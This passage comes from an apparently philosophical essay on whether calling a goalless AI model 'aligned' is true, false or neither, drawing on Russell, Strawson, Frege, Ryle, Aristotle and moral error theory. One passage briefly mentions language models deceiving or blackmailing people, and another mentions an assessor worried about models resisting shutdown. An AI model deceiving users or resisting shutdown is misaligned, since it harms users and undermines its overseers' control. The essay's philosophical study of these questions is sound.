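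It sounds wrong to call "all John's children are asleep" true if John is childless, but "all" may not be the reason. "John's children are asleep", without "all", sounds just as wrong, and Westerståhl takes "Mary's pupils are bright" to require that Mary has pupils. Perhaps the possessive "John's" requires John to have children. If so, the example doesn't show that "all" has existential import. The example also has little bearing on "this model is aligned", which contains neither "all" nor a possessive.

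Some uses of "all" seem not to require that the things described exist. Pima Open's *Module 3*, part of a logic course, gives the example of a harsh military leader who warns that deserters will be shot. The warning is a claim about all deserters, and its purpose is to make sure there aren't any.

However, von Fintel's *Comments on Reinhart's "Topics and the Conceptual Interface"* (2004) argues that such sentences don't support the modern rule. Since there are no unicorns, the rule makes "every unicorn has exactly two horns" true, yet people confidently call it false. Following the linguist Angelika Kratzer, von Fintel suggests that these sentences are about possible situations in which there are unicorns, trespassers or deserters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the fourteenth-century philosopher John Buridan similarly held that "every human is an animal", used in science,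 covers past, future and even possible humans.

"All C's goals match ours" can be read to mean that any goals C had would match ours. On this reading, C's lack of goals doesn't automatically make the claim true. The claim is false if a little more training would give C goals like B's. A developer who plans to keep training C might care more about this claim than about the goals C has today.

Other examples fit the modern rule better. Von Fintel takes one from the linguist Diana Cresti: "Everyone who needed a tetanus shot came in yesterday". A nurse could say this as a routine report even if it turned out that nobody had needed one. Von Fintel admits that such examples are a problem for the view that speakers who use "every" always take for granted that there is at least one case. He thinks a promising alternative is that they do so only when those cases are the topic of the sentence. Similarly,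 an auditor can report "we removed every harmful goal we found" after finding none. But in a conversation about C's goals, "all C's goals match ours" would mislead people.

**What follows from each answer.** If "all" has existential import, "all C's goals match ours" is false, so "not all of C's goals match ours" should be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this kind of result as plainly right, while Westerståhl doubts that "not all" sentences really mean this. His doubt seems justified for C, because "not all of C's goals match ours" sounds like a warning that at least one of them is bad. Some medieval logicians went further. Around 1400, Paul of Venice accepted "some man who is a donkey is not a donkey" as true, because no man is a donkey. By the same reasoning, "some goal of C's doesn't match ours" would be true.

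Strawson's proposal avoids these results but weakens logic. To make room for sentences that are neither true nor false, Strawson counted a step of reasoning as valid if it can never lead from a true sentence to a false one. The logician Timothy Smiley pointed out in 1967 that a chain of such steps can still do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with chimeras, but C's goals work equally well:

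1. No dog is a goal of C's. (True)
2. So no goal of C's is a dog. (Neither true nor false)
3. So every goal of C's is a non-dog. (Neither)
4. So some goal of C's is a non-dog. (Neither)
5. So some non-dog is a goal of C's. (False, since there are plenty of non-dogs and none of them is a goal of C's)

Each step is valid by Strawson's standard, because none of them goes directly from a truth to a falsehood. But the whole argument does.

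The modern rule is logically simple, but it counts some sentences as true that few untrained speakers would call true, such as "All his children are asleep" said of a childless man. Westerståhl remarks that what words like "all" mean looks like an empirical question. Logic alone therefore can't settle whether C is aligned by default, though it shows what follows from each answer.

### A rock and a pocket calculator

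If "aligned" means only that all of a thing's goals match ours, then a rock is aligned, even if it falls and injures someone, because it has no goals that could fail to match.

A pocket calculator doesn't look for another way to reach the right answer when a key sticks, so it has no goals even in the thin sense, and it too is aligned by default. This sounds slightly better than calling a rock aligned, but probably only because calculators do what people want. Suppose a fault makes the calculator show a nurse ten times the correct dose. It still has no goals, so by the plain universal it is exactly as aligned as before, though few people would now want to call it aligned.

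These examples suggest that the plain universal reading makes alignment too easy to achieve. A company could satisfy it by selling a program that recommends medicines at random, or by damaging Model B so badly that it no longer pursues anything. Researchers generally think alignment is difficult, and it would be strange if the surest way to achieve it were to build something useless.

A defender can reply that "the rock is aligned" is true but pointless to say. Westerståhl draws this distinction for "No girls in your class came to the party". If you know the class has no girls, this sentence is inappropriate to say but not false. Someone who says it in good faith and then learns that the class has no girls doesn't have to take it back, because taking it back would mean claiming that some girls did come.

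We can apply the same test to C. Someone who says "C has no goals that conflict with ours" has no reason to retract it after learning that C has no goals at all. But someone who said "C is aligned" as a claim about its goals probably would retract it, or would explain that C is harmless for another reason. So the defence works well for "no conflicting goals" and less well for "aligned".

Calling a model with no goals aligned by default may still be useful. A safety assessor who worries that a model will deceive its users or resist being switched off wants to know whether it has goals that conflict with ours. If it has no goals, that is good news, and it doesn't matter to the assessor that a rock would pass the same test.

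When there are no Fs, "all Fs are G" is true by default, but whether that is good news depends on what the Fs are. If you are allergic to some nuts and ask whether all the nuts in a cake are safe for you, you will be happy to hear that there aren't any. But an inspector who asks whether all the fire exits in a building are clear won't be satisfied if it has none. For the assessor, goals are like the nuts, a possible source of danger. For a pharmacy that wants a model to keep looking when a medicine is out of stock, goals are more like the fire exits, because Model A will look for another shop and Model C won't.

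The assessor would do better to replace "it is aligned" with the clearer "it has no goals that conflict with ours". This differs slightly from "all its goals match ours". For example, a program whose only goal is to alphabetise its own file names has no goals that conflict with ours, but its goal doesn't match anything people want.

The assessor's statement also covers only one kind of danger. The faulty calculator has no conflicting goals, but it could still kill a patient. If C may gain goals through further training, the assessor needs to know what those goals would be.

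### What these readings assume

Russell's analysis determines whether "this model is aligned" is true or false only if "aligned" implicitly contains a description, such as "the model's goal", or a quantifier, such as "all its goals". Unlike the King of France, the subject of this sentence, Model C, exists. The missing things are the goals that the word "aligned" supposedly introduces.

Russell thought a single word could be short for a description. He treated the apparent name "Apollo" as short for whatever a classical dictionary gives as its meaning, such as "the sun-god". Similarly, if m − n is defined as the number which, added to n, gives m, any statement containing "m − n" has to be expanded before we can analyse it. Someone who defines "aligned" in terms of goals can likewise expand "this model is aligned" into a longer sentence about goals. But Russell's theory doesn't determine which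 expansion is correct, and the table shows that the verdict on C depends on the choice.

Other words that seem to contain an implicit "all" differ in whether they apply when there is nothing for the "all" to cover. An orphan is a child whose parents have all died, but a robot child that never had parents wouldn't be an orphan. People are solvent if they can pay all their debts, and that includes people with no debts. So C is aligned if "aligned" works like "solvent", but not if it works like "orphan".

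The rock example doesn't help much here. Nobody calls a rock solvent, though it has no debts, yet a person without debts is solvent. Perhaps "the rock is aligned" sounds wrong because a rock is the wrong sort of thing to be aligned, rather than because it has no goals. C is a fairer test, since people often ask whether language models are aligned.

Christiano's definition and the one from Ngo and colleagues support the comparison with "orphan", because a model must do more than lack bad goals to meet either. On these definitions C isn't aligned, and "C is aligned" is false unless the sentence presupposes that C has goals.

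## The case for a truth-value gap

The argument that "C is aligned" is neither true nor false has three premises:

1. "This model is aligned" presupposes that the model has goals.
2. Model C has no goals.
3. If what a statement presupposes is false, the statement is neither true nor false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the second premise is true by stipulation. The first premise has moderate support on the goal-based reading of "aligned", though the projection tests leave some doubt. The third premise comes from a debate about names and descriptions that refer to nothing, and it does not obviously apply to a model that exists but has no goals.

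### From Odysseus to the King of France

The third premise goes back to Frege's 1892 essay on sense and reference, which distinguishes the sense of an expression, roughly what we grasp when we understand it, from its referent, the thing it stands for. "The least rapidly convergent series" has a sense but no referent, because for every convergent series there is another that converges more slowly.

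Frege applied the distinction to whole sentences too. The sense of a sentence is the thought it expresses, and its referent is its truth value. Since the referent of the whole depends on the referents of the parts, a sentence containing a name that refers to nothing can express a thought and still have no truth value. *Lecture 5* (Coppock, 2012) gives Frege's example, "Odysseus was set ashore at Ithaca while sound asleep". Someone who thinks Odysseus never existed can neither apply the predicate to him nor withhold it.

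Frege also argued that a sentence doesn't assert what it takes for granted in this way. "Kepler died in misery" takes for granted that "Kepler" names somebody. If the sentence also asserted this, its negation would be "Kepler did not die in misery, or the name 'Kepler' has no referent", and nobody understands the negation like that. Similarly, if "this model is aligned" asserted that the model has goals, its negation would be "this model has goals that don't match ours, or it has no goals". Few people would say that "this model isn't aligned" means this. But this reading is less absurd than the one about Kepler, and Christiano's remark that a system is misaligned if it isn't trying to do what we want comes close to it.

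Strawson's "On Referring" (1950) distinguished a sentence from its use. Someone can use the same sentence, "this model is aligned", to say something true about Model A, whose goals match ours, and something false about Model B, whose goals don't. The sentence's meaning consists of the rules for using it, and only what someone states by using it is true or false. So Strawson could agree with Russell that "the King of France is wise" is meaningful, and still deny that anyone who said it in 1950 would have said something true or false.

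Strawson's evidence was how people would react. If somebody seriously told you that the King of France is wise, you wouldn't reply "That's untrue". If pressed, you would say that the question of truth "did not arise", because there is no King of France. Coppock wonders whether this "squeamishness" counts as a fact.

People may be less reluctant to call "C is aligned" false. An engineer who hears the claim might reply "well, it hasn't got any goals", which resembles "there is no King of France". But "no, it isn't trying to do anything" also seems a reasonable reply, and it treats the claim as false.

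**Two meanings of "presupposes".** On Strawson's 1952 definition, which Malinowski quotes, a statement can't be true or false unless what it presupposes is true. This makes the third premise true by definition. But the first premise becomes much stronger, because it now means that "this model is aligned" has no truth value unless the model has goals, which is the argument's conclusion.

The linguistic tests show at most that people who call a model aligned take for granted that it has goals. If "presupposes" means only this, the first premise is plausible, but the third needs a defence. The argument is invalid if it uses this weak meaning in one premise and the strong meaning in the other.

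Malinowski adds that, under weak assumptions, Strawson's definition is equivalent to a simpler one: P presupposes Q if both P and not-P entail Q. So if "C is aligned" presupposes that C has goals, "C is not aligned" must entail that C has goals, not just suggest it. But "C is not aligned, because it has no goals" doesn't sound like a contradiction. A defender of the gap has to treat this "not" as a rejection of the question, like the "not" in "Jill is not happy, she is elated!"

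Some critics reject the third premise. Boer and Lycan, in *The Myth of Semantic Presupposition*, argue against the idea that some sentences have special implications, distinct from ordinary entailments, whose falsity affects the sentence's status. Martin (1979), in *Some Misconceptions in the Critique of Semantic Presupposition*, replies that such criticism falls far short of disproving logicians' formal versions of the theory. Even if Martin is right, a workable logic of truth-value gaps doesn't show that the English word "aligned" produces them.

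### Russell's reply

In *My Philosophical Development*, Russell (1959) reprinted his 1957 reply to Strawson. The two agreed that "the King of France is wise" is meaningful but not true when there is no king. They disagreed about whether to call it false, which Russell thought was "a purely verbal question". He found it more convenient to define "false" so that every meaningful sentence is either true or false. He didn't claim that ordinary usage supported him, but he didn't think it supported Strawson either.

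Russell imagined a country that bars people from public office if they consider it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. An atheist there might use Strawson's theory to say that he doesn't consider it false, because he believes there is no such ruler. Russell thought people would regard this atheist as "a somewhat shifty character".

A seller of Model C could be shifty in the same way. Suppose a law forbids companies to sell a model if they believe the claim that it is aligned is false. The seller could argue that "C is aligned" isn't false, because the question doesn't arise. This would be a poor excuse, but the law may be badly drafted. A law against selling models that the company doesn't believe are aligned would cover C on either theory, since Strawson's followers agree that "C is aligned" isn't true.

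Russell's reply doesn't refute the truth-value gap either. If the choice between "false" and "neither true nor false" is only a matter of convenience, someone who prefers the second makes no mistake.

Tensmeyer (2012), in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, argues that Russell and Strawson both put too much weight on the word "false", and that their real disagreement was about logical structure. On Russell's analysis, someone who calls the King of France wise asserts, among other things, that there is a king. Strawson denied that the speaker asserts this. They would still disagree about this if they agreed on how to use "false". There is a similar disagreement over whether a developer who signs a certificate that C is aligned certifies that C has goals or only assumes it.

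Russell wouldn't have settled this by asking how the sentence strikes people, because he never meant his theory to describe what people have in mind when they use descriptions. He imagined Strawson accusing his charlady of theft, and her replying, "I ain't never done no harm to no one." Russell would have said that she was telling the truth, even though by the grammar of Strawson's own speech her words would mean that at some moment she was injuring the whole human race. He wanted to replace confused everyday thoughts with more accurate ones. Someone who took this approach to alignment could replace "C is aligned" with "C has goals, and they all match ours", which is false, without claiming that this is what people meant before.

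### This model exists

Unlike the King of France, Model C exists. Strawson lists "this" and "that" first among the expressions people use to refer to a single thing, and someone who points at C and says "this model is aligned" successfully refers to it.

Calling a model with no goals aligned is different from pointing at an empty server rack and saying "this model is aligned". Cohen (2008) gives an example similar to the empty rack in *Strawson*, where somebody points and says "She is on fire" when no woman or girl is nearby. Cohen thinks Strawson's theory fits such cases best, because the speaker has arguably broken a rule for using "she" and so has failed to say anything true or false. Descriptions don't have to depend on context in this way. Russell complained that Strawson's argument relied on the word "present" in "the present King of France", and would have failed if the example had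 said "in 1905" instead.

Strawson held that making a statement normally involves picking something out and attributing something to it. If the speaker picks nothing out, there is nothing to attribute a property to, so, as Cohen stresses, the speaker makes no attribution and therefore no false one. But a speaker who calls C aligned has picked out C, so Strawson's reason for expecting a gap doesn't apply.

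Strawson's 1950 theory seems to imply that the claim about C is false. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Strawson treats the conditions for correctly ascribing something as "part of what is stated", while the conditions for correctly referring to something never are. If a thing must have goals to be correctly called aligned, then a speaker who calls C aligned falsely states, among other things, that C has goals. So anyone who relies on "On Referring" for the third premise will have trouble keeping the first.

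A defender of the gap could rephrase the sentence so that its subject is the model's goals. Someone who says "this model's goals match what people want" tries to refer to C's goals and fails, like someone who talks about the children of a childless man. But "this model has goals that match what people want" mentions the goals in the predicate, and it looks plainly false of C. "This model is aligned" is closer to the second sentence, because its subject is the model.

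Where a sentence mentions the missing thing seems to matter, as Strawson later acknowledged. *Is There a Uniform Explanation for Strawsonian Contrast Cases?* gives the example "New Zealand was visited yesterday by the king of France", which seems false, while "the king of France is bald" seems merely odd. Manuel García-Carpintero, writing in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that we readily call "I had breakfast with the king of France" false.

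García-Carpintero accepts that some sentences lack a truth value, so these examples don't count against gaps in general. But they show that the third premise is too strong. The premise should be that some statements with false presuppositions are neither true nor false. Its defender then has to explain why "C is aligned" is one of them.

Modern theories can represent a gap that comes from a predicate. They often treat a predicate as a function, a rule that takes a thing and returns a truth value. For "aligned", the rule could be:

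- aligned(x) = true, if x has goals and all of them match what people want;
- aligned(x) = false, if x has goals and at least one of them doesn't match;
- aligned(x) is undefined, if x has no goals.

This gives a gap for C without any failure of reference. Rothschild's treatment of "stopped smoking" has the same structure. But we could just as easily replace "is undefined" with "= false" in the last line, and the formalism gives no reason to choose one over the other. The study of category mistakes might provide one, since it concerns what happens when we apply a predicate to something it doesn't fit.

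### Alignment as a category mistake

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle coined the term "category mistake" in the first half of the twentieth century. He thought sentences containing category mistakes reveal what kinds of things there are. For example, "Saturday is in bed" is absurd and "Gilbert Ryle is in bed" is not, so Saturday and Ryle belong to different categories.

Ryle was extending an idea of Russell's. Some paradoxes arise from asking whether a set is a member of itself, and Russell avoided them by restricting "is a member of" so that the question has no meaning. Ryle hoped to dissolve other philosophical problems in the same way. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he called the dualist view of mind and body a category mistake. A follower of Ryle might try to dismiss the question of whether C is aligned as a category mistake too.

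People who write about AI sometimes call alignment a category mistake too, but many of them mean something different. In *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake*, Sharpe objects to the idea that a clever team could solve alignment once and for all. Sharpe expects alignment to need constant adjustment, as parenting and marriage do, because people disagree about what they want and both they and the AI will change. This argument assumes that the AI has aims, so it doesn't help with C.

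Other criticisms of the concept of alignment also leave C's case open, because one could accept them without having a view about models that have no goals. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, doubt that developers can reach a "fully aligned end state", since nobody can list all the uses and outputs of a general-purpose model. *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment* (2026) questions whether alignment is binary, or a natural kind.

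Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) come closer to Ryle. They call it a "conceptual error" to take deception or blackmail by language models as evidence of failed alignment or malign agency. In their view, the models have absorbed statistical patterns from the record of human social life and don't reason morally. Fenoglio's objection to talk of aligning a model's goals is closer still. But even if "C is aligned" is a category mistake, it may have a truth value, because philosophers disagree about what is wrong with category mistakes.

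| What is wrong with a category mistake | "C is aligned" | "C is not aligned" |
|---|---|---|
| It has no meaning | Meaningless | Meaningless |
| It has a meaning but expresses no claim | Nothing to be true or false | Nothing to be true or false |
| It expresses a claim with no truth value | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| It has a truth value but is odd to say | False | True |
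| Its presupposition fails | Neither, or false, depending on the theory of presupposition | Neither, or true but odd |

Ryle held that category mistakes are meaningless, and by the 1950s this was the orthodox view. In 1954 the logician Arthur Prior complained that anyone who thought them false had to count themselves "among the heretics". W. V. O. Quine dismissed the orthodox view in 1960 as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most linguists still seem to hold that category mistakes are grammatical but meaningless.

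This view of "aligned" is hard to defend. Suppose I say "the system I am thinking of is aligned". If I am thinking of Model A, the remark is ordinary and true. If I am thinking of C, it is supposed to be meaningless. But my listeners understand the same words equally well in both cases, without knowing which system I have in mind, so the sentence doesn't lose its meaning because of what I am privately thinking about.

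A defender could insist that only the sentence with C's name in it is meaningless. Then "the system I am thinking of is aligned" would be meaningful even when the speaker is thinking of C, but replacing the description with C's name would make it meaningless.

"C is aligned" raises an extra difficulty that "the number two is green" doesn't. Nobody has to investigate the number two to discover that it has no colour, but whether a model has goals is a matter for research, and the answer may change with further training. If "C is aligned" were meaningless only because C has no goals, people might have to test C before they could tell whether they had understood the sentence, and the sentence would gain a meaning if C acquired goals next week.

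People can also report such claims. "The developer said that C is aligned" makes sense and may be true, and it is hard to see how it could have a meaning if part of it had none. A similar problem arises when engineers knowingly pretend that C has goals. On Paul Grice's influential account of metaphor, listeners work out what a speaker means from the literal meaning of the words, so the words must have one.

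On a more cautious view, the sentence is meaningful, but a speaker who applies it to C doesn't express a proposition (a claim that could be true or false). "The system I am thinking of is aligned" can then express a proposition when I am thinking of A but not when I am thinking of C.

On one version of this view, "The number two is green" may lack content because "green" is a flexible word and nothing in a conversation about numbers settles which property it stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests this with "This pen is green. So is the number two." The first sentence fixes the property, so a lack of context can't be what leaves the second without content. The same test applies to "Model A is aligned. So is C," where the first sentence fixes what "aligned" means.

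Another version holds that alignment and a goalless model can't be combined into a claim. But suppose I say "the system I am thinking of is aligned" while thinking of A. I have expressed a claim, and we can ask whether that same claim would have been true if I had been thinking of C, which has no goals. We may not know the answer, but the claim already exists, and in the imagined situation it attributes alignment to C. So there seems to be no general obstacle to claims that a goalless model is aligned.

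If this view were right, it would support a gap only in a loose sense. The third premise concerns a statement that lacks a truth value, but on this view there would be no statement.

The gap argument requires "C is aligned" to express a claim that is neither true nor false. In 1972 Richmond Thomason worked out a logic for such claims using a technique called supervaluation, which starts from every possible way of assigning truth values to category mistakes. A sentence is true if it is true on all of these assignments, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

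If "C is aligned" is a category mistake, some assignments make it true and others make it false, so it is neither true nor false. But "either C is aligned or C is not aligned" is true on every assignment, because each assignment makes one half true. Thomason's method therefore preserves the laws of classical logic, unlike simpler logics with gaps.

James Shaw used words like "everything" as evidence that some claims have no truth value. Suppose Bob's yard contains some trees and a pile of planks. If someone says "Bob uprooted everything in his yard and burned it", we take "everything" to cover only the trees, but in "Bob burned everything in his yard" we include the planks. Shaw proposes that "Bob uprooted a plank" has no truth value, and that listeners leave out the planks so that the whole sentence will have one. Similarly, somebody who says "every system in the pharmacy is aligned" probably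 doesn't mean to include the light switches.

Poppy Mankowitz replied with the case of Xerxes, who has put away the cables on his desk but left the books. "Xerxes untangled and put away everything on his desk" seems false, although nobody can untangle a book. Even if listeners do leave things out, they may do so only to avoid odd claims, whether or not those claims have a truth value. The example of the pharmacy is inconclusive for the same reason. It is also unclear whether listeners would leave out C, as they leave out the light switches.

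The most serious objection to the idea that some claims lack a truth value is Timothy Williamson's argument that it contradicts basic principles about truth and falsity. Thomason's logic also doesn't explain why some sentences sound odd. If the pharmacy opens at nine, "either C is aligned or the pharmacy opens at nine" is true on every assignment. But someone who finds "C is aligned" confused will probably find the longer sentence confused too.

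Prior's heretics can call "C is aligned" false and "C is not aligned" true, but they then have to explain why category mistakes sound so much worse than ordinary falsehoods. Grice's principles of conversation suggest an explanation. Speakers shouldn't say things they believe to be false, such as "the number two is green", or things that are uninformative because everybody already knows them, such as "the number two isn't green".

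This can't be the whole explanation, since "2 + 2 = 5" is just as obviously false and nobody is tempted to call it meaningless. It also works badly for C. If "C is not aligned" were simply true of a model without goals, an audience that didn't know whether C has goals would learn something from it. Yet it would be a misleading way to tell them that C has none. Perhaps it misleads listeners only because they hear "not aligned" as "misaligned". If so, one can still hold that "C is aligned" is false, but the explanation comes from how people use "not aligned" and has little to do with category mistakes.

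**A failed presupposition.** On Magidor's account, "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour. This account handles longer sentences better than Thomason's logic does. "If numbers have colours, the number two is green" sounds strange but not absurd, because the first half supplies what the second presupposes. The same is true of "C has goals, and it is aligned", which doesn't sound confused and is false because its first half is false.

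The main complaint about this account is that it doesn't distinguish category mistakes from ordinary presupposition failures. "The King of France is bald" and "John stopped smoking" can also have failed presuppositions, but they don't sound odd in the way "the number two is green" does. This weakness in a theory of category mistakes may be an advantage in a theory of "aligned", because C is the same kind of thing as A and B, and more training might give it goals. In this respect, C is more like a man who never smoked than a number without a colour. "C is aligned" may therefore involve a failed presupposition without being a category mistake in Ryle's sense.

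The account leaves the truth value open. Some theorists hold that a sentence with a failed presupposition has no truth value. Magidor prefers to call category mistakes false, partly because of an argument like Williamson's, but allows that sentences with empty names or descriptions may lack a truth value. On her view, "this model is aligned" may be neither true nor false when the speaker points at an empty rack, but would be false when the speaker points at C.

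García-Carpintero doubts that Magidor can accept gaps for empty names while using such general arguments against gaps elsewhere. He also objects that she gives no reason for choosing "false" beyond saying that category mistakes are "presumably" false. He can't think of any way to settle whether "two is green" is false, other than by stipulation. Whether George Mallory reached the summit of Everest, by contrast, is a question about the world, even if nobody ever finds out.

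Magidor answers that someone who calls a category mistake false is trying to describe the world as it is. C's case at least offers a fact to describe, since researchers could in principle establish that C has no goals. Anyone who takes "aligned" to assert that a model has goals could then call "C is aligned" false without stipulating anything. But someone who takes it to presuppose goals would still have to decide whether a failed presupposition makes a sentence false or leaves it without a truth value.

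## Calling a model neither aligned nor misaligned

Many people would probably describe Model C, the pharmacy model without goals, as neither aligned nor misaligned. This may only mean that "C is aligned" and "C is misaligned" are both false, though it can sound like the claim that "C is aligned" is neither true nor false.

### Contraries and contradictories

Two statements are contradictories if they can't both be true and can't both be false. Contraries can't both be true either, but they can both be false. "The tea is hot" and "the tea is cold" are contraries, because lukewarm tea is neither. When the tea is lukewarm, both statements are false rather than lacking a truth value, and "the tea isn't hot" is true.

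The inference about C goes like this:

1. "C is aligned" isn't true.
2. "C is misaligned" isn't true.
3. So "C is aligned" is neither true nor false.

If a model C is neither aligned nor misaligned, we need a further premise to infer that "C is aligned" is neither true nor false. The premise is that "C is aligned" can be false only if "C is misaligned" is true. This holds if "misaligned" just means "not aligned", as Christiano's remark to Filan suggests when taken literally. Someone who uses the word that way can call C neither aligned nor misaligned only if both claims lack a truth value, though they would more likely call C misaligned. But if "misaligned" means having goals that conflict with what people want, both claims can be false of C, and the inference fails.

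Tiefensee and Wheeler, in *Why formal objections to the error theory are sound*, point out that pairs such as "kind" and "unkind" are normally contraries that come in degrees. "Aligned" and "misaligned" seem to be the same, since people say that one model is better aligned than another. A model might work to get customers their medicines but give too little weight to the price, and its owners might hesitate to call it either aligned or misaligned. That model has goals, so being neither aligned nor misaligned doesn't show that a model lacks goals.

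### "Not aligned", "unaligned" and "misaligned"

The table gives the verdicts for the three pharmacy models on the goal-based reading.

| Description | Model A (good goals) | Model B (conflicting goals) | Model C (no goals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Misaligned": has goals that conflict with what people want | False | True | False |
| "Not aligned", if "aligned" asserts that the model has goals | False | True | True |
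| "Not aligned", if a lack of goals produces a gap | False | True | Neither |
| "Unaligned", as a synonym of "misaligned" | False | True | False |
| "Unaligned": lacks good goals that it ought to have | False | True | Depends on what C is for |

A defender of the gap could say that "misaligned" also presupposes goals, so "C is misaligned" is neither true nor false too. This is consistent, but the fact that C is neither aligned nor misaligned gives no reason to prefer it to the view that "C is aligned" and "C is misaligned" are both false.

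"Unaligned" is the least settled of the three words, because negative prefixes don't have a fixed meaning. "Implausible" means "not plausible", as Tiefensee and Wheeler note, but "unhappy" means more than "not happy", since a stone is neither happy nor unhappy. People also call a model unaligned when nobody has trained it to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests, which is a claim about its history. The last row of the table gives "unaligned" a meaning similar to what Aristotle called a privation.

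### Aristotle on blindness and illness

A privation is the absence of something where one would expect it. In *The Categories*, Aristotle explains that we call a creature blind only if it lacks sight when by nature it should have it. Creatures that by nature never have sight are not blind, and neither are those too young to see yet.

Aristotle thought a creature's nature settles what it should have. Models don't have natures in this sense, so we would have to look at what people built them for. If the pharmacy ordered a model to track down missing medicines, as Model A does, and received C, then C lacks something it should have, and "unaligned" seems a fair description. If the pharmacy only wanted something to recite opening hours, C lacks goals in the way a stone lacks sight. The comparison isn't perfect, since Aristotle held that nobody recovers from a privation (the blind don't regain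 their sight), while developers can retrain a model.

Aristotle also considered statements about someone who doesn't exist. If Socrates exists, exactly one of "Socrates is ill" and "Socrates is well" is true. If he doesn't exist, both are false, but "Socrates is not ill" is true, because Aristotle held that either a statement or its negation must be true, whether or not the subject exists.

C exists, so it is more like a Socrates who is still too young to see. Aristotle says that "Socrates has sight" and "Socrates is blind" are both false at that age. By the same reasoning, "C is aligned" and "C is misaligned" are both false, and "C is not aligned" is true. This explains why C is neither aligned nor misaligned without positing a truth-value gap.

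Aristotle's rule makes some very misleading statements true. The linguist Ariel Cohen's *How to Deny a Presupposition* quotes a scene from a Robert Graves novel in which the emperor Claudius asks whether a missing witness is ill. An official replies that the man isn't ill now, though he has been. Claudius concludes that the man has recovered, but the official then tells him that the man is dead. A developer who says "our model isn't misaligned" about C could mislead a buyer in much the same way.

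### Keeping or rejecting a presupposition

A defender of the gap has to explain why "C isn't aligned, because it has no goals" sounds true.

A standard solution is that "not" has two meanings, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy refers to the linguist Laurence Horn's discussion of it. Both meanings swap true and false, but they treat a sentence without a truth value differently. If "not" keeps the sentence's presupposition, the negated sentence has no truth value either. If "not" rejects the presupposition, the negated sentence is true. "C isn't aligned" is therefore neither true nor false with the first meaning, and true with the second.

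Horn's own account is different. As Ariel Cohen explains it, "not" has one meaning but two uses. Speakers ordinarily use it to deny a claim, but they can also use it to object to a remark on any grounds, including its grammar. If someone says you trapped two "mongeese", you can answer, "I didn't trap two mongeese, I trapped two mongooses." Horn calls this second use metalinguistic negation, and thinks people use it when they reject a presupposition. Someone who says "C isn't aligned, because it has no goals" would then be objecting to an earlier remark that C is aligned.

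However, Horn holds that a sentence with a false presupposition is literally false and also unsuitable to assert. On this account, if "aligned" presupposes goals, "C is aligned" is false rather than neither true nor false. Its ordinary negation is true, but also unsuitable to assert without further explanation.

Ariel Cohen argues that "not" isn't ambiguous in either way. Gerald Gazdar observed that no known language has separate words for the two supposed meanings. Rejecting a presupposition also differs from objecting to a remark, which is called metalinguistic negation. Words such as "any" and "ever" go with ordinary negation but not with metalinguistic negation. "These errors aren't sometimes serious, they're always serious" makes sense, but not if "ever" replaces "sometimes". Yet "any" is acceptable in "the King of France doesn't have any hair, because there is no King of France", which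 rejects a presupposition. "Anybody" is also acceptable in "C isn't aligned with anybody's wishes, because it has no goals", which suggests that the "not" here is the ordinary one.

If so, the easiest explanation is that "C isn't aligned" is true and "C is aligned" is false. But someone who thinks "C is aligned" is neither true nor false can appeal instead to what linguists call local accommodation. A word like "not" or "never" can apply to a presupposition, as "maybe" sometimes does, so that the sentence as a whole no longer presupposes it. *Attributing Error Without Taking a Stand* (Perl and Schroeder 2017) gives the example "if it never rained today, it never stopped raining today, either", which makes sense only if the second "never" applies to both the rain and its stopping. Likewise, "C isn't aligned, because it has no goals" may deny the combined claim that C has goals and that they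 match ours. That denial is true, and "not" has only its ordinary meaning, but "C is aligned" by itself could still lack a truth value.

"C is aligned" could therefore still be neither true nor false, even though "C isn't aligned, because it has no goals" is true. But anyone who defends this view has to say which negation of "C is aligned" lacks a truth value, since this one has one.

### If nothing is wrong, is everything permitted?

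The closest worked-out parallel is moral error theory, which holds that moral claims are meant to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts. J. L. Mackie defended a well-known version in 1977. In its standard form, the theory holds that all moral claims are false.

Moral error theory has a problem with negation. If "stealing is wrong" is false, then stealing isn't wrong, and so it seems to be permitted. Salinger (2021), in *Defending the Kratzerian presuppositional error theory*, describes the result as a contradiction, because error theorists seem committed to saying both that every action is morally permitted and that none is.

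Charles Pigden calls the difficulty the Doppelganger Problem (*Nihilism, Nietzsche and the Doppelganger Problem*, 2007). As the blog Atheist Ethicist (2016) summarises it, if it is false that an act is morally prohibited, then it is true that the act isn't morally prohibited. But this also looks like a moral claim, so some moral claims are true, and the error theory is wrong. Pigden responds by restricting the theory to the claim that non-negative moral judgements are false.

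Russell had made a similar restriction in 1922, during a brief period as an error theorist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy*, he counted as false only propositions in which "good" has a "primary occurrence". Roughly, these are claims that something is good, so a wide-scope denial that it is good can still be true. But it isn't always obvious which claims are negative. As *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* notes, "permitted" and "required" are interdefinable, so it is hard to say which is positive.

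**Permissible and impermissible as contraries.** Joaquin (2023), in *On the Alleged Error of Formal Objections to Normative Error Theory*, sets out the argument against error theory step by step. For lying, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that every moral claim is false.
2. Then "lying is impermissible" is false.
3. Either a statement or its negation is true, so lying is not impermissible.
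4. Every action is either permissible or impermissible, so lying is permissible.
5. But "lying is permissible" is a moral claim, so by the first step it is false.

In *Why formal objections to the error theory fail*, Streumer and Wodak (2021) reject the fourth step. They think "permissible" and "impermissible" are contraries, so an error theorist can call both false. "Lying is not impermissible" normally suggests that lying is permissible, but only because people assume that every action is one or the other. A speaker can cancel the suggestion by adding that lying isn't permissible either.

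Streumer and Wodak's main evidence is an analogy with spiritual purity. Some communities have classified objects as spiritually pure or impure. If there is no such thing as spiritual purity, "this house is spiritually impure" is false, but it would be absurd to conclude that the house is spiritually pure. They add that "immortal" can't just mean "not mortal", because then every inanimate object would be immortal. Similarly, the number 157 is neither permissible nor impermissible.

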